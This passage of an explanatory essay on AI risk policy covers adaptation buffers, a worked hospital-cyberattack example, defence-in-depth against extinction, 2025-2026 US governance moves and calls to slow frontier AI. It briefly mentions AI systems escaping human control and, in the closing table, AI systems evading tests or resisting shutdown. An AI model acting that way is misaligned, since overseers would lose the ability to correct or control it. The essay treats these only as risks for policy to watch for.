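Toner combines a short delay with resilience. Leading developers usually reach a dangerous capability, or can see it coming, some time before it becomes widely available. She calls this period an *adaptation buffer*. During it, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

If hospitals need nine months to secure their computers against a new kind of attack and the buffer is six months, they will be exposed for three months. Developers could close the gap by keeping the capability private for three months longer, or researchers could forecast it three months earlier. Toner supports both. She praises companies for testing how much their models help people make biological weapons, because the results give the authorities an early warning.

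How well this works depends on the size of the buffer. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the gap between the best AI systems and publicly available ones is a few months at most. A new technique could also make already downloaded models much better at hacking, which might leave no buffer at all. Toner accepts that adaptation may fail if AI advances very quickly, and she does not offer it as a solution to AI systems that escape human control.

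### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Bernardi and colleagues show where adaptation can interrupt a harm. They divide the path to harm into five stages: developers create a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use does some initial harm, and the initial harm leads to wider damage. Restriction and slowing affect the first two stages. Adaptation takes those as given and acts on the other three:

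- **Avoiding** makes the dangerous use harder or more costly, for instance by punishing it.
- **Defending** prevents the use from doing its initial harm.
- **Remedying** limits the damage that follows.

To deal with fake videos that mislead voters, a government could make election interference a crime, news organisations could label authentic footage so voters can recognise it, and in an extreme case the authorities could rerun the election. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun votes.

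Bernardi and colleagues also apply the framework to a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. Regulators could keep AI out of some important decisions until it has proved trustworthy, much as they require trials for new medicines. They could require a person to approve other decisions. As a remedy, agencies could remove harmful AI systems from critical roles, as competition authorities act against companies that abuse their power. But this remedy works only while people still have the influence to use it, so avoidance matters more here than in the election example.

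Adaptation has to continue as the technology changes. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle of three steps:

1. Identify and assess the risks.
2. Identify and assess possible responses.
3. Put the best ones into practice and measure whether they work.

They define resilience as the capacity to keep carrying out this cycle, which is slightly narrower than the capacity to absorb harm and recover.

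### One harm from start to finish

The following example uses invented numbers. Criminals make 20 serious attempts a year to shut down hospital computers in one country, a quarter of the attempts succeed, and each success disrupts a hospital for 30 days. The country has 20 × 0.25 × 30 = 150 hospital-days of disruption a year.

Before releasing a new AI model, its developer discovers that the model can find flaws in software that most hospitals use. Officials expect criminals to have equally capable free models in six months. They estimate that the number of attempts and the success rate would then both double, raising the loss to 600 days.

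The officials next look for measures at each stage. Police forces in several countries agree to trace and arrest attackers, which reduces attempts from 40 to 30. Trusted security teams use the new model to find and fix flaws before criminals exploit them, and the success rate falls to 20%. Hospitals store copies of their records offline and practise working without computers, so an attack disrupts them for only 10 days.

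| Situation | Attempts | Success rate | Days lost per success | Total days lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new capability | 20 | 25% | 30 | 150 |
| It spreads and nobody responds | 40 | 50% | 30 | 600 |
| Avoidance only | 30 | 50% | 30 | 450 |
| Defence only | 40 | 20% | 30 | 240 |
| Remedy only | 40 | 50% | 10 | 200 |
| All three | 30 | 20% | 10 | 60 |

With all three measures, hospitals lose fewer days than they did before the new capability existed. But a year later, officials find that attacks still disrupt hospitals for 20 days on average, so the real total is 120. Most hospitals bought the backup systems but never practised using them. More software for detecting attacks would not solve this, so the officials pay for practice sessions. When a more capable model appears, they repeat the whole process.

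Any of these steps could fail in the ways Bernardi and colleagues describe. Small hospitals may not hear about the threat or may lack the staff to respond, and attackers may live in a country that will not cooperate. People took decades to act against smoking even after its dangers were widely understood.

Adding up the days makes sense because the country can recover from each attack. It would work poorly for an engineered virus that could spread worldwide, since humanity might not recover from even one successful attack.

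### Layers of defence

For dangers on that scale, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), separate three layers. *Prevention* stops a catastrophe from starting, *response* stops it from becoming global, and *resilience* keeps some people alive if it does. Extinction requires all three to fail:

chance of extinction = chance prevention fails × chance response then fails × chance resilience then fails

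If these chances are 10%, 20% and 5%, the chance of a global catastrophe is 10% × 20% = 2%, and the chance of extinction is 2% × 5% = 0.1%. As the EA Forum's *Defense in depth* explains, halving any one of the three halves the risk of extinction, however large or small that chance was to begin with. But halving one may be far more expensive than halving another.

Better survival shelters might halve the chance of extinction, but they would leave the chance of a global catastrophe at 2%. Better prevention or response reduces both risks. Someone who expects grave but recoverable disasters should therefore spend most on prevention and response, while someone worried about extinction should also pay for survival measures such as shelters.

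The layers can interfere with one another. Suppose a government's severe restrictions on AI cut the chance of prevention failing from 10% to 5%, but also deny access to vaccine researchers, raising the chance of response failing from 20% to 50%. The chance of a global catastrophe would rise from 2% to 2.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that restriction could have this kind of result.

The framework fits an outbreak better than gradual disempowerment, which has no clear beginning and might leave everyone alive. It also provides little reassurance if a superintelligence could defeat all the layers at once.

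### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

American states have begun to build resilience through transparency laws. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, will require large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents from January 2027. In Illinois, employers who use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion have had to tell workers since January 2026.

Other states did less than their lawmakers had hoped. A Utah bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a version based mainly on notices. A privacy group complained that the new version drops many safety and testing requirements,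 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

The federal government also tried to limit what states could do. A presidential order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November 2026 one of the bill's co-authors proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress that month, which improves the new version's prospects, but her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the negotiations.

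Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence at the White House in September 2026. They promised internal controls and outside auditors. The accord also belongs mainly to resilience, since auditors can find weaknesses but cannot stop a company from building anything. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed it but argued that one company breaking its promises could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

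In the same month, the United States and China agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for discussing incidents. The channel could help the two countries respond to an accident before it becomes a crisis, but it does not limit what either builds. American and Chinese experts had been meeting unofficially since 2019, and Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* presents their ideas for cooperating against misuse by terrorists and criminals. Both governments have a clear interest in preventing such misuse, even if they keep competing.

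Restriction has mostly meant controls on chips. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. In November 2026, it moved towards tighter controls with a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties now want to add stricter limits to the annual defence bill.

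### The calls to slow down

In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for the means to slow AI if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). A government could develop those means without yet deciding to use them.

Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He wanted companies to spend the time on better monitoring, alignment, testing and research into what happens inside AI models, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*. This work would make AI systems safer, but it would not create new jobs or protect a free press. A slowdown would help with those problems only if governments also used the time to address them.

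On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for a law on the most advanced AI. Companies would assess risks before training a model or using it internally, submit to mandatory testing and accept independent evaluators on their premises. They would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. Regulators could block models that crossed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he did not say what the thresholds should be.

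Anthropic made smaller changes itself, delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and saying it would try a 14-day wait before using new models to improve future ones (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*). Smaller research projects continued during the delay. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI systems could surpass human intelligence, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

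In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days absurdly inadequate. He considers six further generations of Anthropic's models, where waiting 14 days after each would add only 84 days. The longer wait Amodei wants in law would add between 12 and 18 months, which is useful but much shorter than the three years in the earlier example of a law. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Halving that pace would roughly return development to its speed without that help.

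In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a much longer pause of about ten years, during which factories would make AI chips that can run existing models but cannot efficiently train new ones. Nautilus interviewed two of them in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Because people could keep using today's AI, the plan would do more to prevent a future superintelligence than to prevent job losses from existing systems, although institutions would gain time to deal with those losses. In Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

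### The case against slowing

President Trump refuses to slow AI development. According to InfoCom, he has played down the wider dangers and argues that strict rules would let China catch up. China's government has not agreed to slow down either. A September headline in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China called the American companies' proposal a "Cold War tactic". One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks an agreement could be harder to reach than the Cold War nuclear arms treaties.

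Many people outside the two governments are unconvinced too. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Some critics suspect that large AI companies want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. Amodei would apply the law only to the most advanced developers, which answers part of this complaint, but those developers might still help write the rules that govern them.

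The strength of the argument about China depends partly on the verdict. If AI disruption is recoverable, a country that slows down could lose a lot by falling behind a rival and become only modestly safer. If the main danger is an AI system that nobody can control, winning the race would not protect the winner. The argument is also much stronger against a long pause by one country than against audits, incident reports or a wait of a few weeks.

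Amodei accepts part of it. He calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project draws the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. He says that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he would pause as soon as possible to show that the United States is serious, then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026)). If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

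Lifland's plan is reasonable if he is right about how long alignment will take, but otherwise the pause would delay medical and economic benefits for little gain. Both he and a sceptic could support preparing for an agreement now, by developing ways to check what the other side is training, without yet deciding how long a slowdown should last.

### When adaptation does harm

An attempt to limit one danger can create others. Requiring people to prove they are human before they open a social media account would make it harder for AI-controlled accounts to spread lies, but if the system stored users' names, it could also help a government identify its critics. Preventing anyone from obtaining a cheap technology could eventually require the constant surveillance that Bostrom considers for a vulnerable world.

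Restrictions can also weaken the defenders. The US government once limited exports of encryption software and wanted built-in access to private communications, partly because criminals could use encryption to hide. It later relaxed the restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. Narayanan and Kapoor use this history to argue that a government should need especially good reasons for a measure that takes effect before there is evidence of harm, limits people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. They do not rule out such measures, and requiring clear evidence of harm would make little sense if the harm might be extinction.

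Concentrated control is a danger even if the people in charge mean well. If thousands of businesses rely on one approved AI model, a single flaw could expose them all. Worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. A government that wanted to silence opponents or help its friends might also try to take control of a licensing agency. Having several independent bodies share licensing decisions would reduce that risk but make the decisions slower.

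Rules can also lock in today's assumptions. A law might label all AI in insurance "high-risk", even though reading a scanned form is far less dangerous than deciding whether to pay a claim. Another might require a person to approve every decision, which would discourage companies from developing better kinds of oversight (Narayanan and Kapoor give both examples). Regular reviews and expiry dates make such mistakes easier to correct, but an expiry date is risky for a safeguard that people might need permanently.

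Successful adaptation can create a less obvious danger by widening access to powerful AI. Bernardi and colleagues count it as an advantage that a well-prepared society could let more people use the technology, and it is one if the preparations work. But if they turn out to be inadequate, many more people will already have the technology, and reversing course will be harder.

### When to change course

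Whether a disaster has happened is a poor test of a safety policy when disasters are rare, because a bad policy can look successful for years. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) suggests measuring a society's resilience to advanced AI before the shocks arrive, by defining the capacities that matter and choosing ways to measure them. For the hospitals above, officials could count how many can treat patients for a week without computers.

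The following signs would suggest that a response needs to change:

| Sign | Likely problem | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery from similar attacks takes longer each year | Resilience is falling behind | Pay for repairs and practice, and delay the release of related capabilities |
| New capabilities reach attackers before defenders can prepare | The adaptation buffer is too short | Forecast earlier, or keep capabilities private for longer |
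| Free models soon match the restricted ones | Restriction no longer keeps the capability from attackers | Move money from enforcement to defence |
| Officials must watch more people each year to enforce the same limit | The cost to freedom is rising | Narrow the limit or let it expire |
| A pause ends without better safety results | Developers did not use the time well | Set specific targets before extending it |
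| AI systems repeatedly evade tests or resist shutdown in real use | People may not be able to correct failures as they appear | Rely less on resilience and more on slowing or restriction |
| Essential services cannot run if people switch off their AI systems | People are losing the ability to change course | Restore human skills and backup systems before automating further |

It helps to agree in advance who will take these measurements and what result will trigger a change. Once a policy exists, companies, officials and voters who benefit from it have a reason to explain away bad results. Outsiders should therefore also judge whether a company's pause worked or whether an agency still needs its emergency powers.
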